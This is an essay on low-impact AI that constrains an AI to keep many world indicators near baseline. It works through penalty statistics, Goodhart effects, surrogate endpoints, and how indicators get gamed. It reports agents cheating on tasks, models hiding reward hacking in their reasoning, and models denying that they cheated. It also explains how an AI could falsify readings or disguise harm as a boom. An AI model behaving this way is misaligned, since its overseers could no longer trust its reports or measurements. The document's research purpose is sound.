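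| Number of indicators | R | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | less than 10^−29 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | less than 10^−2,900 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | less than 10^−290,000 | almost exactly 1 |

With 10,000 indicators and no AI, the number of "yes" readings averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. With the AI, the average is 5,100, two standard deviations higher. No single indicator changes much, but someone who saw all of them could usually tell whether the AI was on.

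These figures are calculations for this example, not published findings, but they agree with known theorems. Renner's *On the Variational Distance of Independently Repeated Experiments* proves a bound that grows with the square root of the number of indicators and allows a distance of at most 0.81 for 10,000 of them. A lemma in *Convergence Rates of Markov Chains on Spaces of Partitions* (2012) implies that for any fixed shift, however small, the distance approaches 1 as the number of indicators grows. With a billion indicators, a shift from 0.5 to about 0.50003 in each gives a distance of 0.68.

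A very long list could therefore give nearly every useful plan the maximum penalty. In the earlier choice between a modest plan with a task score of 0.8 and a sweeping plan with a task score of 1.0, if the penalty is about 1 for both, their net scores are 0.8 − μ and 1 − μ. The AI does nothing while μ is above 1. As soon as the operators lower μ below 1, it chooses the sweeping plan, and no value of μ makes it choose the modest one. Armstrong and Levinstein feared this sudden jump from doing nothing to acting dangerously.

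Armstrong's weighted sum of deviations avoids both problems, but its effect depends on how the designers adjust the weights as they add indicators. If they add a weight for each new indicator and leave the others unchanged, the penalty for a plan that moves everything slightly keeps growing. If they shrink the weights to keep the total at 1, each indicator matters less. With a million equal weights, a plan that caused 100,000 extra deaths and changed nothing else would have a distance of only 0.1.

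### Linked indicators and wider ranges

Real indicators aren't independent. Electricity use, GDP and tax receipts tend to rise and fall together, so a long list behaves like a shorter one. Suppose 10,000 indicators follow bell curves, every pair has a correlation of 0.01, and the AI raises each indicator by 0.02 standard deviations, which matches the shift from 0.50 to 0.51. The total variation distance is then 0.08, compared with 0.68 if the indicators were independent. The 10,000 indicators detect this change about as well as 99 independent ones would, and adding more with the same correlation could never make the list better than 100 independent ones.

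But if the AI raises half the indicators and lowers the other half by the same amount, the distance is 0.69. A change that breaks the usual pattern stands out more than one that looks like an ordinary good year. This is useful when a harmless plan happens to boost the economy a little, but it also gives an AI with a harmful plan a reason to make its effects look like a boom.

Designers could also keep the penalty from reaching its maximum too easily by using wider bins. Suppose there are a million independent indicators, each with a normal range that it leaves only one time in a million. Without the AI, all of them stay in range with probability 0.37. If the AI shifts every indicator by a tenth of a standard deviation, this probability falls to 0.32. If it shifts every indicator by a full standard deviation, about 50 of them leave their ranges and the probability is almost 0. R and the total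 variation distance now both separate the two plans. R rises from about 0.04 for the small shift to 0.37 for the large one, and the total variation distance rises from about 0.05 to almost 1.

The drawback is that each normal range extends nearly five standard deviations either side of the average. The AI could move any one indicator, including yearly deaths, by three standard deviations, and R would be only about 0.01. A longer list detects broad changes better, but it needs wider ranges to avoid constant false alarms, which makes each indicator less sensitive. Designers would probably want narrow ranges for the few indicators that matter for their own sake and wide ranges for the many that serve only as alarms.

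The AI also has to be able to calculate the penalty. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) reports that finding the exact total variation distance between two sets of independent yes-or-no variables is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, with no known efficient exact method. But *TV between Bernoulli products, up to constants* (Smirnov, 2026) gives efficiently computable upper and lower bounds that stay within a constant factor of each other, however many variables there are. That may be accurate enough for a penalty whose weight the designers have to tune anyway, but the result doesn't cover indicators that depend on each other.

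### Checking the AI's forecasts

A long list is also hard for people to check. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models humans and AIs that start with different beliefs and exchange messages until they nearly agree on the expected values of several quantities. One of these quantities could be the probability that electricity use stays in range, so each indicator adds another forecast to agree on.

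For one human and one AI that are perfectly rational, Nayebi's method needs a number of messages that grows in proportion to

M × D

plus a term that depends on M and on how closely they must agree. M is the number of quantities, and D is the largest number of possible states that any of them involves. A separate lower bound rules out a general shortcut when there are exponentially many tasks or agents. If the states are the cells formed by 30 yes-or-no indicators, D is about a billion. With 100 indicators, it is about 10^30. The growth in cells that is supposed to defeat the AI also defeats anyone who tries to agree with it about all of them.

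*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a less technical account of these bounds, treats the number of states as the bigger problem in practice and adds that the work needed to reach agreement can grow exponentially when agents have limited computing power and noisy messages. Designers could check a sample of forecasts instead of reaching full agreement, but with billions of indicators they would have to trust the AI's own estimates for most of the penalty.

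### The information a safe objective needs

The lower bound that Marklund and colleagues prove on the information in an AI's score approaches the question from the other direction. In full, it is

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ q)

where

D(v ‖ q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

Here D measures how far apart two probabilities are, and v is the value below which a result counts as catastrophic. The quantity q concerns an AI that maximises a score written without any knowledge of people's preferences or of the environment. It is the average value of the result for the best such score, plus half a standard deviation. Finally, p is the best chance a capable AI would have of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

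If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.33 bits, and the score must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about preferences. A simplified version of the proof shows why D is multiplied by a million. It sorts all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers write the score before anyone knows which group that is, so the score has to pick out a safe outcome in nearly every group.

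But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Lowering q to 10^−100 raises the total to about 21 megabytes. Keeping q at 0.01 but making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain raises it to about 290 megabytes. The total is far larger in the paper's power-grid illustration, where a single safe outcome is assumed to take terabytes to specify. The theorem proves that a fixed score needs more information as outcomes become harder to attain, but whether the amount is impossibly large depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

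A long list of indicators doesn't necessarily supply this information, because only bits about preferences count toward the bound. An indicator such as the rotation of Io adds almost nothing. If designers made a yes-or-no choice about each of a billion possible indicators, and every choice reflected what people value, the list would contain at most a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. That would be more than the bound in the first example but far less than the bound in the paper's illustration.

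Whether the bound applies depends on the baseline. The theorem assumes that the AI maximises the average of a score given to each outcome, and that the score doesn't depend on the environment. Numerical targets that the designers set in advance, such as 1,000,000 deaths a year and a GDP of 100, can meet both conditions.

The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines don't meet the second condition, because the same list gives different targets in different environments. Relative reachability and AUP also fall outside the theorem, since what an AI can reach or achieve depends on the environment. R fails the first condition too, because it compares two whole forecasts and can't be written as an average of scores for single outcomes.

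This matters because the theorem's difficulty comes from having to describe safe outcomes without knowing which ones the AI can attain. With a no-AI baseline, the reference point is a world that the AI can attain, or at least come very close to, by doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues treat the result of a useless AI as harmless, so specifying a safe starting point takes little information. But a useful AI has to move away from that point, and the designers need indicators to define which moves count as small. The theorem gives no estimate of how much information that takes.

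The paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. In this setup, the AI maximises λ times its expected score, minus a measure of how far its behaviour departs from a default mix of behaviours. A low λ has much the same effect as a high μ. Some combination of score and λ makes the AI do better than the default, however little information about preferences the designers can provide. The proof uses a score that is mostly random noise with a trace of people's real preferences, and shows that results start to improve as λ rises from 0.

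The theorem doesn't show that a short list of indicators would be enough for an AI that doesn't optimise too hard, because the AI in the theorem can only shift its choices among the default behaviours. These are the best behaviours available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. A low-impact AI searches through every plan it can think of, including plans nobody would come up with by default. The theorem also gives no value for λ, so designers would still have to find a safe setting by experiment.

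## How indicators are gamed or come apart from what they track

A long list of indicators is useful only while each one keeps tracking the part of the world its designers chose it for. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it will. But people usually apply the law to measures that someone is trying to maximize, such as exam results, whereas a low-impact AI only has to leave its indicators where they would have been without it.

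Goodhart's law came from an attempt to hold a measure at a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that in the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for monetary measures that had a stable relationship with it. That relationship broke down, and in 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". No central bank was trying to maximise the money supply, so a measure can stop tracking what it was chosen to track even when it is only being held at a target.

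### Where the pressure comes from

Under the indicator proposal, the pressure to game the indicators comes from the AI's task. The AI gains nothing from a high or low reading, but it searches for the plan that does most for its task while leaving the readings near baseline. If using up a resource helps the task, this search favours plans that use it in ways the indicators miss.

Suppose an AI needs cooling water and its designers use a gauge in a reservoir as an indicator. Across the plans the AI might choose, the true change in the water level averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The gauge's error also varies between plans, because some stir up silt or tilt the gauge. The AI finds 1,000 plans that leave the gauge's reading exactly at baseline and picks the one that uses the most water.

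| Gauge | Typical drop in the true water level |
|---|---|
| No gauge | 32 cm |
| Error with a standard deviation of 10 cm | 23 cm |
| Error with a standard deviation of 1 cm | 3 cm |

In each of these plans, the gauge's error hides a drop of exactly the same size, so an AI that picks the plan with the largest drop also picks the one with the largest error, without having to aim for it. An accurate gauge solves most of this problem, though a mediocre one helps surprisingly little.

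The effect of maximising a measure also depends on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal is very large (the tail of the gap's distribution), as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal.

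Their proof concerns measures that somebody maximises, but large errors matter just as much for a measure that is held fixed. Suppose one plan in 1,000 jams the gauge at its present reading. An AI that considers ten plans has a 1% chance of finding one, while an AI that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find one and can then drain the reservoir without any penalty on that indicator. So a gauge that works in every test with a weak AI may fail with a stronger one.

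### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish. The gauge with ordinary errors is an example of regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind to beat, because a careful reasoner can allow for the expected error. Still, the correlation has to be very high before one quantity is a good guide to another. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) calculates that if two quantities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, knowing one lets you guess correctly whether the other is above its average only 67% of the time. Guessing correctly 90% of the time takes a correlation of 0.95.

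In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the world out of the conditions in which the correlation held. This can happen even when the indicator readings are held fixed, because everything else can still become extreme. Night-time lights track economic activity because people live and work near them. If an AI filled an abandoned region with automated factories, the lights might be as bright as they were before people left. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as especially frightening because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. A wildly abnormal reading would be a warning, but the constraint gives the AI a reason to prevent it.

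Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A county's electricity use would normally reveal a huge new data centre. If the AI paid an aluminium smelter to close for a year, the county's total would stay level and no longer reveal the data centre, even though every meter was still accurate.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with other goals who exploits the proxy. This could be the AI or the company that runs it. A company that loses money whenever an indicator leaves its range has a reason to replace that indicator with a less sensitive one. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable because of the nature of metrics. Designers can therefore hope to make the distortion small or easy to notice, but they probably can't remove it.

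### Faking a normal reading

Tampering means changing a reading, a sensor or a report without changing what it measures to match. In one respect, tampering is easier under a constraint than under a goal of maximising an indicator. An official who fakes a record harvest has to report an unusual figure, which may attract attention. An AI that has to keep its indicators near baseline only needs to fake readings that are roughly what everybody expects.

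In the earlier example with electricity use and a stock index, the modest plan was worth 0.8 − 0.02μ and the sweeping plan 1.0 − 0.42μ, so the AI picked the modest plan for any μ between 0.5 and 40. Now suppose the AI can falsify enough of the readings used to calculate the penalty to cut the sweeping plan's penalty from 0.42μ to 0.05μ. The designers then need a μ of at least 6.7 for the AI to pick the modest plan. If the AI can cut the penalty to 0.02μ, the sweeping plan scores higher than the modest one at every μ.

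Armstrong's 2012 reply, that an AI with a capped task score has little reason to take such risks, still partly holds. At μ = 1, the sweeping plan with penalty 0.05μ scores 0.17 higher than the modest plan. If the effort and risk of failure involved in tampering reduce that score by more than 0.17, the AI will choose the modest plan. But the 0.17 margin is fixed, and a more capable AI will probably be able to tamper with less effort and risk.

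### The thermostat problem

An indicator can also become uninformative even when every reading is accurate. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C with a heater that can supply up to 8 kW. For each degree the room is warmer than the outside air, it loses 0.2 kW with the window closed and 0.4 kW with it open.

| Outside temperature | Window | Heater output | Room temperature | Room temperature if the heater stayed at 4 kW |
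|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | closed | 2 kW | 20°C | 30°C |
| 0°C | closed | 4 kW | 20°C | 20°C |
| −10°C | closed | 6 kW | 20°C | 10°C |
| 0°C | open | 8 kW | 20°C | 10°C |
| −10°C | open | 8 kW | 10°C | 0°C |

Anyone watching only the room thermometer for the first four days would conclude that neither the weather nor the window affected the room. The heater's output shows that both did. On the last day the heater reaches its limit, and the temperature falls ten degrees without any earlier warning on the thermometer.

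Kennaway simulated a simple controller that held one variable steady for 1,000 seconds against a randomly changing disturbance. The correlation between the disturbance and the controlled variable was 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero, although the disturbance acted on that variable directly. The correlation between the controller's output and the variable was 0.002, although each directly affected the other. The disturbance and the output, which were not directly connected, had a correlation of −0.999. Methods that infer causes from correlations usually assume that a cause is correlated with its effect, so they fail for systems of this kind.

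An AI that actively controlled an indicator would make it less informative, and people already control many indicators this way. Suppose an AI begins drawing 3 GW from a grid that normally supplies 30 GW. The grid's operators burn more fuel to keep the frequency at its usual 50 Hz, so the AI's effect shows up in fuel use rather than frequency. Similarly, if an AI's project polluted a city's air, hospitals might treat enough extra patients to keep deaths nearly level, so a list that includes deaths should also include hospital admissions. In general, designers who list a controlled variable should also list whatever its controller uses up to keep it steady.

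Comparing whole forecasts, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, gives some further protection. Suppose a city's yearly deaths normally vary around their forecast with a standard deviation of 30, and an AI reduces that to 3. The average hasn't changed, but the total variation distance between the two forecasts is about 0.80, so the AI incurs a large penalty for making deaths too steady. People could also notice the steadiness, because deaths would stay within 6 of the forecast for ten years in a row about once in 100 million times by chance, but more often than not under this AI. However, an AI that cancelled only its own effects and let ordinary variation through would leave no such sign.

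Experiments can also expose a hidden controller. Kennaway points out that when someone deliberately changes one quantity and another fails to respond, the lack of response may suggest a causal connection. If you turn on a second heater and the room gets no warmer, something is probably compensating. Designers could try this with electricity use by switching a known load on and off, but they could hardly try it with deaths.

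### Hospitals and dictators

Gaming has a longer record in human institutions than in AI systems. English hospital targets of the early 2000s are a useful comparison because many were limits to stay within, like the normal range of an indicator. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) collects evidence from auditors and inspectors on how the health service responded.

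Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" recorded times to bring them below that limit. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting the limit. At Bristol Eye Hospital, staff met the target for new appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

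The targets still had some value. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004, the figure was 5.3%, and auditors linked the shorter waits to greater patient satisfaction. Much of the improvement was probably real, but no one could tell how much from the waiting figures alone. In some ambulance services, though, an implausible number of response times fell just within eight minutes, which suggested gaming. An AI that kept indicators just within their permitted ranges might leave a similar pattern.

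Checking an indicator against an independent measurement can uncover tampering. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared official GDP with satellite readings of night-time light in 184 countries. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported more economic growth. Differences in economic structure and many other country characteristics did not explain the gap, which was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 4% could be reported as 5.4%.

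If a government always exaggerated growth by the same proportion, this would do little harm to the indicator proposal, because the exaggeration would be present both with and without the AI. If an AI reduced true growth from 4% to 3%, the official figure would fall even more, from 5.4% to about 4%. A government that reports 5.4% whatever happens is more dangerous, because the AI's effect on growth would never show up in its GDP figure. Martínez could detect exaggeration because governments had little reason to fake night-time lights. An AI that had to hold both GDP and lights near baseline would have a reason to interfere with both.

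### AI systems that cheat on their measures

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger and colleagues studied tampering in language models directly. They built four text datasets in which each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The task was to distinguish examples where all the measurements were positive because the outcome was real from those where they were positive because something had interfered with them. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but were far from perfect. The models were small by current standards, so the benchmark is now more useful as a statement of the problem than as an estimate of how detectable tampering is.

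Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning, based on a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

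If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, about 11 of every 100 went unmentioned at the start and 46 of every 126 at the end. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model mentioned its cheating about as often throughout, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the silence. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect could be weaker in other models.

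*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an even closer parallel to holding indicators near baseline. The experiment trained language models on coding tasks where they could cheat. Some versions included a KL penalty, which grows as a model's outputs become less like those of a reference model. With this penalty, the model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning stayed near normal and described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty did have some benefit, since models trained without it showed more harmful behaviour in other situations.

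Cheating rates now vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for several more models.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
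| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than tampering. Faisal explains that the test also counts an agent as cheating if it crosses a boundary or reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, though the free-space reading was accurate. The estimates are also rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

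The best results show that capable models need not cheat often, which is encouraging for any scheme based on measures. They are less reassuring for an AI that acts many times, since a model that cheated independently in 0.8% of tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. None of these scenarios tested the case that worries critics of indicators, in which an agent could carry out a far more ambitious plan by falsifying a list of readings.

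Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but some models switch to another method. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from looking up published answers to probing the test's infrastructure. An AI could similarly switch methods if designers protected only the indicators they expected it to falsify.

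### Varied measurements

Armstrong's first defence in 2012 was to require many quantities and varied ways of estimating each one. The reservoir example shows how much the variety matters. With 100 gauges whose errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the AI's chosen plan typically lowers the water by only 3 cm, the same as with one very accurate gauge. If the gauges share some sources of error, so that any two errors have a correlation of 0.25, the drop is about 15 cm, and adding more gauges of this kind would never bring it below 14 cm.

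A satellite picture of the shoreline, a record of water flowing out and a pressure sensor on the bed would probably share fewer errors than 100 gauges from one manufacturer. These three measurements should also report by different routes. If all the readings pass through one computer before they reach the penalty, whoever controls that computer can falsify them together.

Designers might also keep some measurements secret so that the AI could not prepare for them. But in Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI calculates its own penalty, so it has to know which indicators count, and a secret measurement can't be one of them. People could still use secret measurements to check the AI's forecasts afterwards, which would be most useful when harm grows slowly enough for someone to intervene.

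### Beliefs about the world instead of readings

As a deeper defence, Armstrong also suggested giving the AI a good enough understanding of the world that the penalty applies to what it believes is happening there. Suppose a plan would lower the reservoir by 20 cm and make the gauge show no change. A penalty on the reading would be 0. A penalty on the AI's own estimate of the water level would still be 20 units, because the AI knows what the plan would do to both the water and the gauge, so tampering with the gauge would not reduce the penalty on that indicator.

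In their 2015 paper, Armstrong and Levinstein don't think designers need to define each indicator very precisely. For example, they would accept defining the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, but this shouldn't matter, because the AI would still group together worlds with matching signals. They rely on the large number of variables, and contrast this with approaches in which each term must have exactly the right meaning.

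This is convincing for accidental changes but much less so for tampering. If an AI's project happened to close the exchange, the signal would almost certainly change, and the crude definition would work as well as a careful one. But an AI that closed the exchange and sent plausible numbers over the wire would leave the world in the same cell as before. Its penalty would be low even if the penalty used its true beliefs, because those beliefs would be about the signal on the wire. So a loose definition gives up much of the protection Armstrong's defence was meant to provide.

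Armstrong and Levinstein do insist on a careful definition of the AI's probability estimates. The estimates must not be defined as whatever comes out of a particular physical box, since someone can always modify the box. They add that the same flaw might occur in an earlier step, such as the processing of data before it reaches the estimator. It makes some sense to be stricter here than with the wire, because a fake signal on one wire defeats one indicator out of perhaps a billion, while a fake probability estimate defeats the whole penalty.

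An AI that can rewrite itself might also change the penalty R. A standard goal scores outcomes, but the AI calculates R with its own methods of estimation, and Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI tends to change a goal of this kind if it can. One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were too. Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this fully reassuring and think poor programming could be disastrous.

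### Finding out what the AI knows

A penalty on beliefs also requires the designers to find the right belief inside the AI. While a gauge works, the true water level and the reading are nearly the same number, so it is hard to tell from training examples whether the AI has attached the penalty to the water level or to the reading. The distinction matters when something interferes with the gauge and the two numbers differ.

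Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made this problem precise in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a fake picture of it in front of a camera. The AI might know this, but a person watching the footage would think the diamond was safe. The designers therefore train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond using the AI's internal workings.

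The designers want a reporter that translates the AI's internal information into ordinary language. But they can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and a reporter that predicts what a person would believe from the camera gives the same answers in all those cases. Both reporters get a perfect score in training. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in place, the reporter that translates says it is gone, while the one that predicts human beliefs says it is safe.

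Adding training cases where people discover a trick helps only partly, because a reporter can learn to predict what a better-informed person would believe and still be wrong about tricks that nobody would discover. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider favouring reporters that do less computation, on the theory that simulating a person is harder than reading off a fact. Their counterexample is an AI whose picture of the world is so unlike a person's that translating it takes more computation than simulating the person. They want a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample rules out a proposal.

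An indicator scheme needs somewhat less than this, because it only has to recover the AI's estimates for a fixed list of quantities, many of them simple and physical, rather than answer arbitrary questions. The temperature of Venus may be easier to locate in an AI's model of the world than whether a diamond is "safe". But each indicator needs its own translation from the AI's model, and the designers can check a translation only where they already have a reliable measurement.

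Asking a current model is not a reliable substitute. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. These models were concealing something they had done, which may be different from failing to translate an unfamiliar idea. Either failure is enough to make the result wrong when a penalty depends on honest forecasts.

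Reading a model's internal activity has worked better in controlled tests. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers when a certain name appeared in the question, then used simple statistical tools to look for the right answer in the models' internal activity. The best tool recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between the truthful and untruthful settings, but only 75% on questions harder than those used to build it. Designers checking an AI that knew more than they did would mostly face these harder questions.

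## Whether measured variables can stand in for welfare

Even if every reading is accurate and the AI forecasts honestly, the indicators could stay at baseline while people's lives get worse. Holding indicators fixed protects welfare only if the AI's actions affect welfare solely through those indicators. Medical statisticians have studied almost the same condition for decades, because doctors often judge a drug by a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, before anyone knows whether the drug helps patients live longer.

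### When fixed readings mean fixed welfare

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for drugs in 1989 that carries over directly to AI. Let W be welfare on a scale from 0 to 100 and V the cell that the indicator readings put the world in. As before, X means that the AI is on and ¬X that it is off. The condition is

P(W | V, X) = P(W | V, ¬X)

Somebody who already knew all the readings would then learn nothing more about welfare by finding out whether the AI was on. Under this condition, turning the AI on changes expected welfare by

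sum over V of E(W | V) × [P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)]

The change in expected welfare is at most 100 times the total variation distance between the two forecasts. In the earlier example with electricity use and a stock index, that distance was 0.02 for the modest plan, so the change could be at most 2 points.

If the condition fails, the AI has a further effect on welfare:

sum over V of P(V | X) × [E(W | V, X) − E(W | V, ¬X)]

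This is the difference the AI makes among worlds with identical readings. A penalty on indicators doesn't limit it, however high the weight μ.

The condition can fail even when an AI affects welfare only through a single indicator. Suppose a town burns a lot of heating fuel in cold winters and little in mild ones, and both kinds of winter are equally likely. An AI reverses the pattern, so that people freeze in cold winters and waste fuel in mild ones. The forecast for fuel use is still 50% high and 50% low, so the penalty on that indicator is 0. If the designers add outdoor temperature to the list, the total variation distance rises from 0 to 1, because the two combinations of temperature and fuel use that used to occur no longer do.

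*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the general point that short-term measurements standing in for long-term outcomes can carry the whole effect of a treatment and still mislead if a hidden factor, like the weather here, influences both the measurements and the outcome. It also gives a good statistical argument for a long list: each added measurement makes it more plausible that the list captures all of a treatment's effect.

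### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists Prentice's four criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect the outcome, the treatment must affect the surrogate, the outcome must depend on the surrogate, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. The last criterion is the equation above.

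Drug researchers usually hope that an improvement in the surrogate means an improvement in the outcome. An AI's designers need the reverse inference, that no change in the readings means no change in welfare. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes such a requirement, called causal necessity, under which a treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate.

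The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns irregular heartbeats. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and gave each one either a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average follow-up of ten months.

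| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The drugs improved the reading, but the death rate was 8.3% with a drug and 3.5% with a placebo. The additional deaths included deaths from the problem that the reading was supposed to track. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate generally goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

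The CAST researchers also compared eight kinds of non-fatal event, including fainting, angina, heart failure and repeat heart attacks, and found no difference between the groups. This is a closer parallel to indicators that stay at baseline, because anyone watching only these events would have thought the drugs did nothing. A count of deaths would have revealed the harm at once, so the trial is a reason for designers to choose indicators carefully rather than abandon them.

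People also generalized too far from CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to patients with other heart conditions without relevant data. Most of CAST's patients had just had a heart attack, and only 38% had undergone a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor surrogate

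Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain how a measurement can predict which patients will do well and still fail to predict which treatments will help. Some breast cancer patients who take drugs before surgery have no remaining tumour by the time of the operation. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those patients relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no remaining tumour explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

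They give three reasons for such gaps, and each has a counterpart in the indicator proposal:

- A treatment may affect survival directly, for example by being toxic. An AI's project might pollute a river that no indicator covers.
- Healthier patients may do better on both the surrogate and survival, which links the two even if neither affects the other. Rich countries have both more electricity and longer lives, but cutting electricity use by a tenth might not shorten anybody's life.
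- Doctors may react to the surrogate, for instance by treating patients more aggressively when some tumour remains. Governments likewise react to indicators, so an AI that keeps the unemployment rate at baseline while making jobs worse also prevents the response that a rising rate would have triggered.

Surrogates sometimes predict the outcome well. In eight trials of a different breast cancer treatment, which included 21,480 patients, effects on the time patients lived without a recurrence explained 85% of the variation in effects on survival. But this relationship can weaken over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the figure fell from 98% when few other drugs were available to 46% in a later analysis, after better follow-up treatments had appeared. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists a stable relationship between surrogate and outcome as a separate assumption that researchers need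 to apply results from one group of people to another.

To test a list of indicators this way, designers would need records of many AIs that disturbed the world in different ways, with measurements of both the indicators and welfare. They could collect these records for weak AIs, but not safely for an AI capable of taking over a country. The results from weak AIs may not apply to that AI. Buyse and colleagues warn that results for older drugs may not hold for a drug that works in a new way, and a much more capable AI would be an extreme case of a new treatment.

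### What GDP leaves out

GDP is on nearly every list of indicators in this debate, although economists have long doubted that it measures welfare. It is the market value of what a country produces in a year. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that one could hardly infer the nation's welfare from such a figure (Center for Global Development, *Beyond GDP*, 2026). GDP omits unpaid care, free time and how long people live. It doesn't record who receives the income, and it counts the work of cleaning up an oil spill as production without subtracting the damage.

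The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a measure that includes some of what is missing. They ask what fraction of US consumption, combined with US life expectancy, leisure and inequality, would make a person as well off as living with another country's values of all four. In words, their formula is

expected welfare = the chance of being alive at each age × (the value of consumption + the value of leisure), averaged over everyone's circumstances and added up over all ages

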